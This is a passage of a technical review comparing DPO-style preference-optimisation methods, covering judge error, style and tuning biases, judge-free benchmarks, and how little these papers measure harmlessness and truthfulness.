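*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms, including DPO, IPO and KTO, in more than 3,500 training runs on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers gave each algorithm the same search over three settings. DPO and IPO were among the best, together with several simple reinforcement learning methods. The researchers used an online version of DPO and tested no scheme that weights pairs by difficulty or confidence. They calculated win rates by having a larger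 Gemma model compare answers to 200 prompts. They estimated that this judge was right 70% of the time, and a judge that unreliable can hide real differences between algorithms.

Suppose a model's answer is truly better in a share $p$ of comparisons, and the judge errs equally often in both directions. The recorded win rate is then

$$0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p.$$

A true difference of 10 points in win rate shrinks to 4 in the recorded win rates. With 200 prompts, the difference between two recorded win rates has a standard error of about 5 points if the verdicts are independent, so two algorithms would need true win rates about 25 points apart for the difference to be clear. Spangher and colleagues' study can therefore distinguish good algorithms from bad ones, but it can't rank the good ones.

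A judge with a consistent bias towards one style causes the opposite problem, because it can make a difference in style look like a difference in quality. On one test, PLC-DPO's win rate was more than 15 points higher with a reward model as judge than with Claude. Using two judges helps to catch this. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared settings on chat benchmarks with a Qwen judge and then a Gemma judge. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90 for every model except the smallest, where it was −0.27. Agreement does not rule out a bias that both judges share, such as a bias towards detailed answers.

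Length is the best-known of these biases, but correcting for it does not remove every effect of style. In Dubois and colleagues' test, prompting the same model to be concise or detailed still changed its length-controlled win rate by almost 10 points. A weighting scheme that happens to favour pairs with detailed chosen answers could likewise gain several points from style alone. Arena-Hard results without a length correction are more susceptible to this effect.

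A new method also has an advantage if it is tuned more than DPO. Suppose the new method is no better than DPO, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is typical of the five-seed results for WPO. The best of five equally good settings will score about 1.4 points above the average on the benchmark, and the best of 16 about 2.1 points above it. If the DPO figure comes from one run or an earlier paper, that difference looks like a gain. The reported gains for γ-PO on three of its four models, and for AMaPO over SimPO on some models, are about this size.

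Choosing settings on separate prompts avoids most of this selection effect. Wang and colleagues picked settings and checkpoints for their DPO experiments by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores. Copying a baseline score from another paper is riskier still, because even one team's scores on one project are not always comparable. Xu and colleagues caution that the scores from their tuning runs for Apertus 1.5 are comparable only within a single table, because the checkpoints and the versions of the tests changed between experiments.

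Tests without a judge avoid these biases, but they give different rankings. In their survey, Liu and colleagues trained four models with nine losses and averaged the scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. Starting from Mistral 7B Base, ORPO scored highest at 31.6, and DPO scored 26.8. More than half of that lead came from IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, ORPO scored lowest at 32.6, and none of the nine losses matched the model's score of 34.9 before preference training. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, only one loss improved on the starting model, by 0.1 points. A higher win rate in chat can therefore come with no improvement, or a small decline, in these other abilities.

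### Harmlessness and truthfulness

Papers on weighting rarely measure whether a method makes a model safer or more truthful. Their main results usually come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, whose judges compare the overall quality of answers to mostly ordinary requests. A judge may rate a fluent false answer above a hesitant true one. The prompts also seldom test whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

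On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, FocalPO scored higher than DPO, and Uni-DPO scored higher than SimPO. FocalPO and Uni-DPO favour opposite kinds of pair, so these results do not show which kind helps truthfulness. DA-DPO's tests of hallucination concern descriptions of images. Mahadik and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their seven tests with fixed answers, and found that the best settings differed between those tests. The average correlation between the tests' rankings of settings was between −0.10 and 0.27, depending on model size. Settings chosen for chat quality may therefore be poor for truthfulness.

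There is less evidence on harmlessness. CW-PO beat plain DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, but a reward model did the scoring and the two methods may have had different baselines. Spangher and colleagues trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a high score does not show which of the two improved. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues list a safety dataset among those on which AdaDPO has not been tested. Liu and colleagues list AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, among the benchmarks for DPO, but they do not use it or TruthfulQA in their own comparison of losses.

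The survey covers versions of DPO designed for safety, most of which add a constraint or a separate safety objective instead of weighting pairs by difficulty or confidence. It also cites research that found DPO teaches models to bypass harmful behaviour learned earlier without removing it, which may be one reason users can still provoke such behaviour with carefully written prompts.

Weighting could affect safety without changing a chat score. Selective DPO raised Mistral 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, partly because many of the pairs it dropped were about mathematics. If the pairs that teach a model when to refuse are hard to learn, the same filter would drop them too. Extra weight on hard pairs carries a different risk. When both answers in a pair refuse a dangerous request in similar words, training can make both less probable, and some of the lost probability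 may go to an answer that complies. Measuring how often each trained model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones would detect either problem.
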